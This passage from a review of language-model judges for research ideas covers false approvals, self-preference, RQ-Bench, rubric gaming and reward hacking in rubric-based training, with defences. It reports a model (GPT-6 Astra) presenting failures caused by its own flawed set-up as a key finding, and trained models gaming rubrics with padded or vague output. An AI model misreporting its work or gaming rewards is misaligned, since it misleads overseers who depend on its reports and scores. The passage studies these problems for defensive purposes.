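Ho and colleagues also tested several other explanations for the false approvals, including that the judges lacked knowledge of earlier work. To test this one, they used ScholarEval, which searches the literature before it scores an idea. With a cut-off of 5 or 6 out of 10, it approved every proposal. With a cut-off of 8, it approved 73.3% of the high-soundness proposals and 65.7% of the low-soundness ones, among the 396 for which it found enough literature. ScholarEval was worse than the standard prompt at telling the two groups apart, with a d′ of 0.22 compared with 0.67 on the same proposals, though Ho and colleagues call its result a modest improvement because the two errors are better balanced.

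Larger models weren't stricter. In the Qwen3.5 family, the 2-billion-parameter model approved 72% of high-soundness proposals and 69% of low-soundness ones, while the 35-billion-parameter model approved 93% and 81%. Training a model to follow instructions, which might make it too agreeable, made almost no difference in the one model tested.

The models' training data might also have included some of these papers and their public reviews, but any memorized bad reviews should have made the models less lenient. The false approval rate was 77% for proposals from 2026, which models with earlier training data were less likely to have seen, and 74% for the full set. Masking method names changed the results by about one percentage point.

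### Severe and subtle flaws

GPT-5.4 does take a proposal's experiments into account. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measures in 100 high-soundness proposals with ones from an unrelated field, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. They tested only GPT-5.4 and only severe mismatches like these. Their conclusion that models miss subtler flaws comes from proposals whose flaws had not been planted, 35% of which GPT-5.4 approved.

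In October, *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested subtle flaws directly, with newer models. It reconstructed experiment plans from published papers and made a second version of each with one planted flaw, typically by changing about 2% of the text. Some flaws removed the situation in which the proposed mechanism would matter. An equivalent flaw in the skills example would be testing for conflicts between skills on maps where their routes never cross.

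When shown both plans side by side, Claude Opus 5 picked the sound one in both orders for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. A gate normally scores one plan at a time, which is harder. When models scored each plan separately, Opus 5 was again the best, but it gave the sound plan the higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. These figures somewhat understate its ability because the researchers had removed pairs that other models found easy, and their human check suggests that about 14% of the remaining pairs don't contain a clear flaw.

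The models' explanations show that some mistook common practice for proof of validity, and others mistook detail for rigour. One model preferred a plan that leaked information about the right answers, reasoning that disclosing the leak was better than leaving the procedure unspecified. Rewarding specificity in this way is worrying in a judge of certificates, because a certificate exists to make a proposal more specific.

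Telling the models that one plan was flawed raised their accuracy, and naming the type of flaw raised it more. Ebadian and colleagues conclude that models often recognise a problem but give it too little weight. Developers can't provide these hints in practice, because nobody knows in advance which proposals are flawed. But they could give the models separate critiques of each plan, sorted by severity, which also raised accuracy without any hint that either plan was flawed.

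Detailed instructions can help in a similar way. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 177 errors, from subtle to blatant, in astrophysics papers. They compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with long instructions on what to check.

| | One-sentence request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
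| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

The figures, from November 2026, are the shares of planted errors that each model found. Most of the study's reviewing systems had false-alarm rates below 10% on clean copies, so they weren't finding errors just by objecting to everything. A reader could locate and verify the planted errors, such as a wrong sign or a misquoted source. But a plan like MUTUD's contains no false statement, so a judge has to work out what evidence the hypothesis needs and notice that the plan won't produce it.

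## Preference for machine-written questions

A judge that favours certain authors can rank a weak question above a better one written by someone else. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses judges to compare agents built on different models, or machine-written questions with scientists' own. If the judge instead raises every question's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same.

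If Gemini 3.1 Pro judges four equally good questions, one each from itself, Gemma (another Google model), GPT-5.5 and a scientist, it might favour its own. It might favour both Google models' questions, perhaps because the two models had similar training. Or it might favour all three machine-written questions over the scientist's.

The first two effects are forms of *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour text from itself or its own model family beyond what quality warrants. A developer can avoid both by choosing a judge unrelated to the systems being compared, as Lit2Test did. An unrelated judge may still have a general preference for machine-written questions.

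### Why a judge might favour machine-written text

One possible cause is self-recognition. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could pick out their own summaries more often than chance. They then trained models to change this ability, and found that the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them.

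A judge might also favour familiar phrasing without recognising its author. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and it assigns high probabilities to text that resembles its own output. If the judge gives higher scores to more predictable text, it will favour its own style and that of any model that writes similarly. This mechanism could therefore produce all three effects.

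The third possibility is that models have learned similar criteria for a good question. Their training data overlaps, and many of them may favor questions that name a gap, a variable and a metric. This would fit Goel and colleagues' finding that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Rewording a question should weaken the first two mechanisms but not this one.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) finds that self-preference is influenced by the style of the text and the data used in the judge's *post-training*, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to people. Changing the style or the data can help reduce the bias.

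### Separating bias from quality

A judge may prefer its own questions because they are better, not because it is biased. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises this objection to earlier work that asked a model whether its own text was better than another model's.

*Beyond the Surface* measures self-preference by subtracting a *gold judgment*, a separate estimate of quality, from the score a judge gives its own answers. If a judge gives its own questions an average of 8 and the gold judgment is 7, the difference is 1. With rubric scores, it also helps to calculate this difference for other authors' questions, because a judge that adds a point to every score is lenient but has no self-preference. For research questions, the gold judgment would normally have to come from experts, who often disagree.

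Another approach is to have models judge selections instead of generated text, so that writing style can't affect the scores. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. After the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge severity, the judges even showed a small bias against their own selections.

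The bias returned when labels were added. With quality matched, judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them and even though the labels didn't name a model. When an agent reviews its own work, wording such as "here is the question you proposed" in the prompt may therefore raise the score by itself. Developers can easily avoid this by leaving the author out.

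### How RQ-Bench builds its questions

RQ-Bench, which Sinhahajari and colleagues published in June 2026, tests how judges compare models' research questions with those that scientists pursued. The researchers began with about 200,000 computer-science papers from January 2025 to April 2026. They kept the most-cited 10% in each subfield, then dropped any that hadn't appeared in a journal or at a conference. The benchmark has 1,434 questions from 746 papers.

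Papers rarely state their research question in one neat sentence, so language models reconstructed it in four steps:

1. Qwen3.5 identified the earlier papers that had most influenced each paper, as inspirations or competitors.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the paper's main ideas and contributions.
3. Gemini 3 Flash used the passages that cited the earlier work to identify the gaps the paper addressed.
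4. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote questions linking those gaps to the paper's contributions.

Human checkers agreed that the source paper addressed the reconstructed question in all 50 cases they examined. The questions are therefore faithful to the papers, but the papers' authors didn't write them.

Gemini also had access to each paper's answer to its question, and sometimes included that answer in the question it wrote. One paper was about speeding up a language model by having a smaller model draft text for the larger one to check. The reconstructed question asks how a step-by-step scoring model could improve accuracy by keeping good drafts that the usual check would reject. This comes close to proposing a method, which a research question is supposed to leave open.

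Six models then read the influential earlier papers, listed their gaps and wrote five questions for each case. They usually found the same general topic as the authors but asked something different. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (a broader question that fully covers the authors'), each model's closest question averaged between 1.00 and 1.33. This gives little sign that the models had memorised the authors' questions.

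### The three novelty scales

The judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored each question from 0 to 3 on three scales.

| Scale | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | Paraphrases something in the earlier papers | Frames the problem in a way the earlier papers don't |
| Gap addressing | Targets no gap | Targets a substantive, central gap |
| Non-obviousness | The next experiment any reader would propose | A striking angle that the earlier papers don't hint at |

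The judges were instructed to compare each question only with the earlier papers, without using any other knowledge of the field. A question that someone else had already answered could therefore get full marks. An off-topic question got 0 on all three scales. That rule may have lowered the scores of some of the authors' questions, since scientists often take an idea from one area and use it in another.

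### Scores alone and side by side

Sinhahajari and colleagues had the judges score the questions both alone (standalone scoring) and side by side, with the authors' question and one model's five questions in the same prompt. In both settings, they compared the authors' question with the model's highest-scoring question. In the combined result, the model wins only if both judges score its best question higher than the authors' question, and it loses if either judge scores it lower.

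These are GPT-5.5's results for non-obviousness:

| Judge | Alone: win, tie, loss | Side by side: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5%, 48.4%, 7.1% | 79.3%, 12.4%, 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3%, 49.1%, 7.6% | 53.3%, 39.2%, 7.5% |
| Combined | 27.2%, 59.1%, 13.7% | 49.1%, 36.8%, 14.1% |

GPT-5.5's combined win rate rose from 27.2% to 49.1%, almost entirely because ties became wins. Most of the shift came from Gemini, which had to separate questions it had scored equally when scoring them individually.

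Much of the apparent strong preference for machine-written questions comes from comparing five of GPT-5.5's questions with only one from the authors. If a judge scored all six at random, without ties, each would be equally likely to come top, so the model would win five times out of six, or 83%. With ties, the win rate would be lower, but wins and ties together would still come to at least 83%. Both judges' side-by-side results fit this pattern, as we would expect if the judges found GPT-5.5's typical question about as non-obvious as the authors'.

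Gap addressing is an exception. Gemini ranked GPT-5.5's best question above the authors' in 88.9% of cases, which is more than can be explained by GPT-5.5 having five questions to the authors' one. This is unsurprising because the models had been prompted to find gaps in the papers and write questions that would close them.

The judges don't automatically reward a question because a machine wrote it, and they tended to favor the authors' questions over those from weaker models. Qwen3-30B's best question won or tied on non-obviousness in only 60.4% of side-by-side comparisons with Gemini as judge and 72.7% with DeepSeek. Both are below 83%, so the judges would apparently rate Qwen's typical question as more obvious than the authors'.

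### Neither judge put its own model first

RQ-Bench also tests self-preference, because both judges were among the six models that wrote questions. The table gives each model's side-by-side win rate against the authors on non-obviousness.

| Author of the questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69.9% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.7% | 52.8% |
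| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63.9% | 49.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 39.5% | 31.2% |

Both judges ranked GPT-5.5 above their own model, and also did so for originality and gap addressing. This doesn't rule out self-preference, because GPT-5.5's questions might have been good enough to rank higher despite it.

Comparing the two judges gives a better estimate of how much they favour their own questions. Gemini's questions did 5.8 percentage points better than DeepSeek's when Gemini was the judge, and 3.3 points better when DeepSeek was. These gaps differ by only 2.5 points, and would differ by much more if each judge strongly favoured its own questions. Even the 2.5 points may arise because Gemini's win rates cover a range 1.8 times as wide as DeepSeek's.

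Gemma came second when Gemini was the judge and fourth when DeepSeek was, which may be a faint sign that judges favor related models. But the models in the middle of the table are close together, and one pair of related models is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

Gemini's part in building the benchmark is further evidence against a simple explanation based on style. Gemini 3.1 Pro worded the authors' questions, so if it mainly favoured its own prose as a judge, it should have preferred them to GPT-5.5's. It preferred GPT-5.5's questions instead, and this probably had more to do with their content, or with the kind of question that models tend to ask.

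### The experts' verdicts

Sinhahajari and colleagues then took 50 cases from language processing and machine learning. Two experts from those subfields compared the authors' question with GPT-5.5's best, without knowing which was which. They judged only non-obviousness, using the same rubric as the models.

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
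| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

In one case, the earlier paper described AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. GPT-5.5 asked how to change the program to handle a special shogi rule about kings that enter enemy territory. The authors asked how to use AlphaZero's kind of search to train language models to reason. Both experts chose the authors' question, but both judges chose GPT-5.5's.

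The experts look sensible in this example, but the comparison was uneven because the prompt had told the models not to introduce themes from outside the papers they were given. The AlphaZero paper isn't about language models, so GPT-5.5 would have had to break its instructions to ask the authors' question.

Comparing five GPT-5.5 questions with the authors' one also affects the judges and the experts differently. A judge's verdict depends on whichever of the five scored best, while the experts saw only one of them, already picked as the best. This inflates the judges' preference for GPT-5.5 relative to the experts'. But if the judges' scores were a good guide to non-obviousness, the experts should have seen one of GPT-5.5's better questions, and they still tended to prefer the authors'. The result is worrying despite the uneven comparison, because developers often use judges this way, to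 choose the best of many questions.

Only two experts judged the questions. Leaving out ties, the second expert chose the authors' question in 28 of 47 cases, or 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%, so that expert's choices are compatible with no preference. The experts may also have recognised some of the authors' questions, which came from highly cited papers in the experts' fields.

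Sinhahajari and colleagues emphasise that the experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases and the judges in 52%, while an expert and a judge agreed in only 22% to 40%. Correcting for chance makes this contrast much smaller. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published percentages, is 0.21 between the experts, 0.09 between the judges, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the four pairs of an expert and a judge.

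The experts and the judges therefore tended to have opposite preferences, but there is little sign that the members of either group shared a standard. A larger study would need to assign several experts to each question and let them rate all five of the model's questions.

RQ-Bench covers only computer science, and its questions come without certificates. Experts in a field where experiments take years might value different things. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared the newest models' research with published work by a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This comparison doesn't show how a judge model would have ranked those questions.

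### Narrow questions

The experts often described the models' questions as narrow, more like small adjustments to an earlier paper than new directions. Sinhahajari and colleagues first tried to measure this with software that estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. The authors' questions were closer to the earlier papers than the models' were. Evidently a question, such as the one about the shogi rule, can be narrow without resembling the paper's summary.

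They then had the judges score two aspects of narrowness directly, from 0 to 3, with lower scores for broader questions. *Source-boundedness* is how much a question depends on the earlier paper's own method, data, results or setting. *Diagnostic framing* is how much it asks for analysis, such as finding which factors explain a result, instead of a new method or direction. "Which kinds of reasoning step does this method score wrongly?" is high on both.

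The authors' questions averaged 0.47 for source-boundedness, while even the least source-bound of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged 1.17. In standalone scoring, GPT-5.5 won only 4.3% of these comparisons and lost 71.7%. This is much stronger evidence than the novelty results, because GPT-5.5 lost even when only the best of its five questions counted. The same judges that gave its questions high marks for novelty also rated them as narrow when the rubric covered narrowness.

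When judges scored each question alone, their scores for diagnostic framing barely separated the questions, and GPT-5.5 lost 2.9% of comparisons. When they saw the questions side by side, GPT-5.5 lost 53.4%, even though the instructions told them to score each question independently. Showing questions together can therefore change the scores despite such instructions. This effect may also have contributed to the rise in GPT-5.5's novelty win rate.

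Sinhahajari and colleagues say that source-boundedness closely follows what experts mean by obviousness. In the 50 expert cases, the question a judge found less source-bound was also the one Expert 1 found less obvious 72% or 76% of the time, depending on the judge. For Expert 2, it was 46% or 50%. Always picking the authors' question would have matched Expert 1 in 78% of cases and Expert 2 in 56%. The source-boundedness scores show that the models' questions were narrower overall, but they don't yet help predict which question an expert will prefer in a particular case.

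Some of the narrowness came from the prompt, which asked for specific, answerable questions that stayed within the papers. When the researchers removed these instructions, the average source-boundedness of Gemini's broadest questions fell from 1.00 to 0.47 with Gemini as judge, the same as for the authors' questions. Gemini's novelty scores also fell, from 2.39 to 1.90 for originality and from 1.81 to 1.46 for non-obviousness.

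Sinhahajari and colleagues infer that the judges confuse narrowness with novelty. They may be right, but the new questions could also have been vaguer and actually less original. Experts would have to compare the old questions with the new ones to find out, but they didn't. They instead compared 50 of the new questions with the authors' and preferred the authors' in 62% and 56% of cases. Gemini preferred its own question in 50% of cases and the authors' in 22%, while DeepSeek was almost evenly divided.

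A developer can at least add a separate rubric score for source-boundedness, meaning how heavily a question depends on a single paper. Source-boundedness shouldn't automatically count against a question, since a close study of one method's weaknesses can be valuable. But with the score, readers could see when a question rated highly for novelty may be source-bound.

### What self-preference can't explain in FirstResearch

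DeepSeek both generated and judged the packages in FirstResearch's benchmark. Wang describes the benchmark as a same-model comparison, meaning that one model wrote the packages for all four systems, so self-preference could have raised every system's scores. If DeepSeek added 0.3 points to anything it had written, removing that bonus would lower FirstResearch's average from 4.76 to 4.46 and the runner-up's from 4.32 to 4.02, leaving the lead at 0.44.

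Gemini, the second judge, gave all four systems slightly higher average scores than DeepSeek did. Gemini may just give higher scores in general, but there is no sign that DeepSeek scored its own output unusually high.

Self-preference could still contribute if the bonus differed between systems. For instance, FirstResearch's extra steps might make its text more typical of DeepSeek than the other systems' text is. A preference shared by DeepSeek and Gemini is harder to rule out. If both models give higher scores to questions about thresholds, FirstResearch will benefit, because its repair step steers questions towards thresholds. Wang lists style and preference bias among the study's limitations, and only a comparison with domain experts' ratings could show how much they matter.

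### Overlooking faults in one's own work

Models can also misjudge their own work by overlooking its faults. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested leading models on tasks from its own work. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when its own set-up had caused them. A judge that makes the same mistake when it reads a minimal test would approve the flawed design, whoever wrote it.

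## Questions built to satisfy the rubric

A judge that favors no author can still overrate a question that an agent built around the judge's criteria. *Rubric gaming* means raising a rubric score without a matching improvement in the quality the rubric is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, if a rubric rewards precise thresholds and an agent adds one to every question, the scores may rise even if the questions don't improve.

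Sharing criteria with an agent is acceptable in itself. Student essays often get better when teachers explain how they will mark them. Sharing criteria becomes a problem when a text can meet a criterion without having the quality that the criterion is meant to measure.

### What FirstResearch shares with its judge

FirstResearch ranks its certificates on the same five dimensions that the judge later scores, and its repair step calls for thresholds and other boundary language. To measure what each part contributes, Wang ran an *ablation*, which means removing parts of a system and comparing the results. Each version produced one package for each of the ten topics, and DeepSeek scored the packages.

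| Version | Average score (0–5) | Difference from full system |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate only, without the later review steps | 4.90 | +0.10 |
| Full system | 4.80 | |
| No self-improvement step | 4.76 | −0.04 |
| No request for boundary language | 4.44 | −0.36 |
| No gate repair | 4.30 | −0.50 |
| No mechanism model | 3.78 | −1.02 |
| No certificate | 0.92 | −3.88 |

Gemini gave similar averages, with 4.88 for the certificate-only version, 4.74 for the full system and less than 1 for the version without certificates. The full system's average on the same topics was 0.04 lower with DeepSeek and 0.12 higher with Gemini in the earlier comparison with other systems, so the differences among the top three versions may be due to chance.

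The repair step makes a bigger difference. FirstResearch leads TreeSearchScientist, which averaged 4.32, by 0.48. That lead shrinks to 0.12 without the request for boundary language and disappears without any repair. The repair may have made the questions easier to test, or it may have supplied wording that the judge rewards, and scores from the same rubric can't show which.

The later steps, in which models criticise the package, did not raise the score. Wang argues that they still help scientists by exposing weaknesses, and that the benchmark mostly doesn't measure this benefit. That is reasonable, but it points to a danger of tuning a system to a rubric, because a developer who kept only the parts that raised the score would delete the criticism.

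### Why the score fell to 0.92

Wang concludes from the last row of the table that the certificate is essential. The result could mean that writing a certificate leads the agent to a much better question, or that the judge gave almost no points because the package lacked the fields it was told to score.

The other systems' results support the second reading. Those systems averaged between 4.12 and 4.32 without FirstResearch's derivation steps, so if removing the certificate had only made the questions worse, FirstResearch's score should have fallen to roughly that level. Instead it fell to 46 points out of a possible 250, even though this version skipped only the certificate and the gate, and presumably still defined its terms and built a mechanism model.

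The other systems' packages had all passed the gate, so they had the fields the judge checked for. A judge scoring the falsifiability of a package with no falsifier might well give it 0, however good the question is.

This is an inference from averages, and a technical fault could have produced the same figure, since two normal packages averaging 4.6 and eight blank ones scoring zero would also average 0.92. Wang's public repository includes saved packages, which should show whether the fields were empty and whether all ten scores were low. Either way, the 0.92 is poor evidence that certificates improve questions. The drop of about one point when the mechanism model was removed is more informative, because that version still produced certificates.

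### A control study of a "Popperian" prompt

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a hypothesis gains scientific standing by surviving serious attempts to refute it. Some programmers now tell coding models to treat each program as a conjecture and try to refute it with severe tests. In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (June 2026), İşcan examined whether such a prompt improves the code or only the score a judge gives it.

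İşcan built the prompt up in stages, starting with only its section headings. The study also had a placebo, a prompt of similar length that gave general programming advice without any of Popper's ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored outputs against a rubric. Separately, automatic tests checked whether programs from Claude and a very small Qwen model worked. The Qwen model had eight tries at each problem.

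| Prompt | Rubric score (0–20) | Claude's programs that worked | Problems the small model solved within eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special prompt | 4.62 | 95.1% | 34.8% |
| Headings only | 9.11 | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Headings and procedure | 13.22 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Headings, procedure and severity formula | 14.00 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Full Popperian prompt | 14.38 | 95.7% | 56.7% |
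| Placebo | Not reported | 96.9% | 54.3% |

The rubric score tripled between the first row and the full prompt, but with either model, the full prompt produced no more working programs than the headings alone. The small model did much better with any structured prompt, including the placebo, so structure helped but the Popperian procedure added nothing measurable. Claude's results are less informative because almost all its programs worked even without a special prompt.

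İşcan also gave the judge a text that contained the Popperian labels but no code or procedure. The judge gave it 10 out of 20 for substance, while real outputs from the corresponding prompt averaged 14. The judge's scores were highly consistent across repeated scorings, so the 10 looks like a systematic error. Lit2Test's comparison of labelled fields with prose couldn't have revealed this error, because both versions had the same content.

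The study's rubric scores come from three hand-written design tasks, while its working programs come from a standard set of coding problems, so the columns describe different outputs. The study also doesn't cover research questions. Its design is still a good model for testing certificates, because it separates the content of a procedure from the appearance of having followed one.

In a final test, the small model used the Popperian rubric to choose the best of its own eight programs for each problem. Its choices worked 25.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a random choice. A judge that always recognised a working program would have reached 56.7%.

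### Picking the best of ten

Developers often have an agent write several questions and keep the one with the highest score. How much this helps depends on the judge's validity. Suppose that scores correlate with merit at 0.42, as they did for the imaginary judges who mostly rewarded surface form, and that both are normally distributed. The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in merit is smaller:

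gain in merit = correlation × gain in score = 0.42 × 1.54 ≈ 0.65 standard deviations

A perfect judge would have chosen a question 1.54 standard deviations above average in merit. These judges' scores correlate with surface form at 0.83, so the question they choose is also about 1.28 standard deviations above average in fluency, confidence and technical vocabulary, which is about twice its gain in merit.

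Choosing from 100 questions raises the expected gain in score to 2.51 standard deviations and the expected gain in merit to 1.05. Selecting from more questions therefore still improves merit, but the winner's score becomes more misleading because the gap between the two gains grows from 0.89 to 1.46.

This can distort comparisons between agents. If two agents write equally good questions, but one submits the best of ten and the other submits its only attempt, the first will lead by an expected 1.54 standard deviations in score but only 0.65 in merit. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of selection. Its model writes ten research ideas and then picks the one it considers most novel. This is partly for fairness, because the rival systems make many more model calls per idea. However, giving the model a comparable computing budget doesn't stop selection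 from inflating the chosen idea's score relative to its merit.

The calculation also assumes that the relationship between score and merit stays the same. That is plausible when a judge picks from a fixed set of questions, but much less so when a developer trains the agent to score higher, because the agent can learn to write text it would rarely have produced before, and the judge may be much less accurate on that text.

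### Training on rubric scores

The best evidence that rubric training can help comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, in which Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model to write research plans. A language model extracted a research goal and ten grading criteria from each of thousands of published papers. The Qwen model saw only the goal and wrote a plan, which a frozen copy of the same model graded against the criteria. Training then made the model more likely to write the kinds of plans that scored well.

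Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals, with three experts for each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and its plans scored an average of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. This is evidence that training improved the plans, but it doesn't show that the model can produce better questions, because the goals came from papers scientists had already written.

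The gains were uneven:

| Criterion | Share of comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Meets the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The trained model's plans became more complicated, but the frozen grader didn't detect this. Its scores for cost and effort improved during training, while those given by a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, got worse. The two graders' overall scores also began to diverge after about 120 training steps, as the plans filled with unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version of the model from step 100.

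*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from training models to answer medical and science questions. *Reward hacking* means raising a reward without achieving what the reward stands for, so rubric gaming is one form of it. The paper separates two causes of reward hacking, a grader that misapplies the rubric and a rubric that leaves out something important.

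A better grader reduced the first problem. The researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the grader that three stronger models all judged unsatisfied. When GPT-4o-mini graded medical answers, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, but with a stronger grader it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion, which suggests that rubrics should split such criteria.

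Training with the stronger grader did not fix the second problem. Judges that applied the medical rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without a rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

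A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving things out. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational.

The same imbalance can affect certificates, because FirstResearch's gate has no rule against trivial questions or needless thresholds. An agent trained against such a rubric would have a strong incentive to add material and little incentive to remove it.

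The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words after noticing that training made them longer. They gave credit for a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan met seven general guidelines, including cost and the absence of overlooked flaws. They also stopped training early. The studies differed in their tasks and in whether experts or models made the final comparison.

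Training models to generate research ideas has produced similar failures. Salimi and colleagues rewarded a model when a judge decided that its idea matched the abstract of a published paper. While testing more than fifty versions of the judge's instructions, they found that the model earned rewards with ideas that were too long, too vague or full of irrelevant detail. In some cases the judge credited the model with ideas it had not written.

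They responded by having several models debate each verdict. On 177 examples labelled by seven experts, 85% of the ideas that a single judge rewarded deserved it, compared with 100% for the final debating panel. The 100% is probably too high, because the researchers used the same examples to refine the panel, and further training could expose new errors. But they report that experts rated the trained model's ideas above those of competing systems for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness, so training with these rewards apparently helped.

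### Defences

Hiding the grading rubric is a sensible start, because an agent can't copy criteria it never sees. But it isn't sufficient when the agent trains on the scores, because the scores carry information about the criteria. Goel and colleagues hid the rubric from the model that wrote the plans, and the two graders' scores still diverged.

The task can also reveal the grading criteria. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model could infer 31% and 34% of the criteria in two of the datasets from Goel and colleagues from the research question alone. Some overlap is legitimate, because a plan should meet the requirements in its goal, but a model may earn those points by restating the requirements. *PaperGym* draws its questions from each paper's goal and background and its reference answers from the method and experiments, which cut the share to 3.7%. A model judge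 chose the plan from a model trained on this data as the best of three in 58.1% of comparisons, but it isn't clear that experts would agree.

Another approach is to change the criteria during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly removed about 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that a model could not rely on any one of them. They used a stronger judge to score the models on a set of science questions. Without the random removal, a model's score peaked and then fell by 21.5 points. With it, the drop was 16.4 to 18.0 points. The improvement is worthwhile because the method needs only a one-line change to the software, but most of the decline remained.

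Developers can also change the rubric or the feedback. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training begins. *DeepInnovator* (2026), which trains models to produce research ideas, separates the score from the comments on how to improve an idea. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study how gaming starts by planting known biases in a judge and observing when a model begins to exploit them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). Researchers can also use planted biases to test a warning system, which is unlikely to catch an unknown bias if it misses a planted one.

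For comparing agents, it is more important to build questions with one rubric and grade them with another that was written separately. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) show why in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. They had a model revise answers to 105 health questions until each answer passed every criterion in a rubric written by a language model, then graded the revised answers with rubrics written by experts.

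The revised answers passed at most a net 11% of the expert criteria that the original answers had failed. The gain was reliably above zero for only one of the three models that wrote rubrics. When the researchers instead made answers fail the model-written rubrics, the answers lost 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had previously passed. A model-written rubric can therefore be good at detecting damage to an answer but a poor guide to improving one. Standard comparisons, such as the correlation between scores from the model-written and expert rubrics, did not reveal this difference.

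FirstResearch could keep its preference for thresholds in the gate and have domain experts who haven't seen the gate's rules write the grading rubric. The experts might ask whether there is any reason to expect a threshold, or whether knowing it would change what other researchers do. If a repair raised scores on the gate's rubric but not on the experts' rubric, that would be a warning sign of gaming but not proof, because the repair might have improved something the experts' rubric left out.

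Researchers could also borrow İşcan's placebo, which, unlike Lit2Test's sham edits, removes the useful content and keeps the form. A *placebo certificate* would have the same headings and length as a real one but give general background instead of a specific mechanism, test and falsifier. The judge would score the same question with each certificate. If the placebo scored nearly as well, the score would mostly reflect the presence of a certificate.

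Even a large gap between the genuine certificate and the placebo would show only that the judge responds to the certificate's content. To find out whether writing certificates leads to better questions, researchers would have to generate questions with and without them, remove every certificate, and ask domain experts to compare the questions without knowing which had been generated with certificates.

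## How closely judges follow domain experts

Several studies have had judges and human experts rate the same hypotheses or proposals. In some, the judges agreed with the experts little better than chance, and in one the best judge agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The studies used different judge models, experts, criteria and kinds of text, so their figures can't be compared directly.

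### Scientists rating hypotheses about their own work

The largest comparison, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had written about puzzles in the scientists' own recent preprints. Of these preprints, 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, and the rest in social science and chemistry. For each preprint, one model extracted the puzzle and its factual background but left out the paper's own hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses, and each scientist received five that differed clearly in meaning.

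Scientists rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility (whether someone could design a concrete experiment to test it) and probability of being true. They also rated how willing they were to pursue it. Of the 112,101 scientists who received an invitation, 5,259 gave usable answers, which produced 25,139 sets of ratings.

Three judges scored the same hypotheses with the same rubric and scale: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. No judge's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the authors' ratings on any criterion. The judges scored almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the authors often rated weak hypotheses very low. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points.

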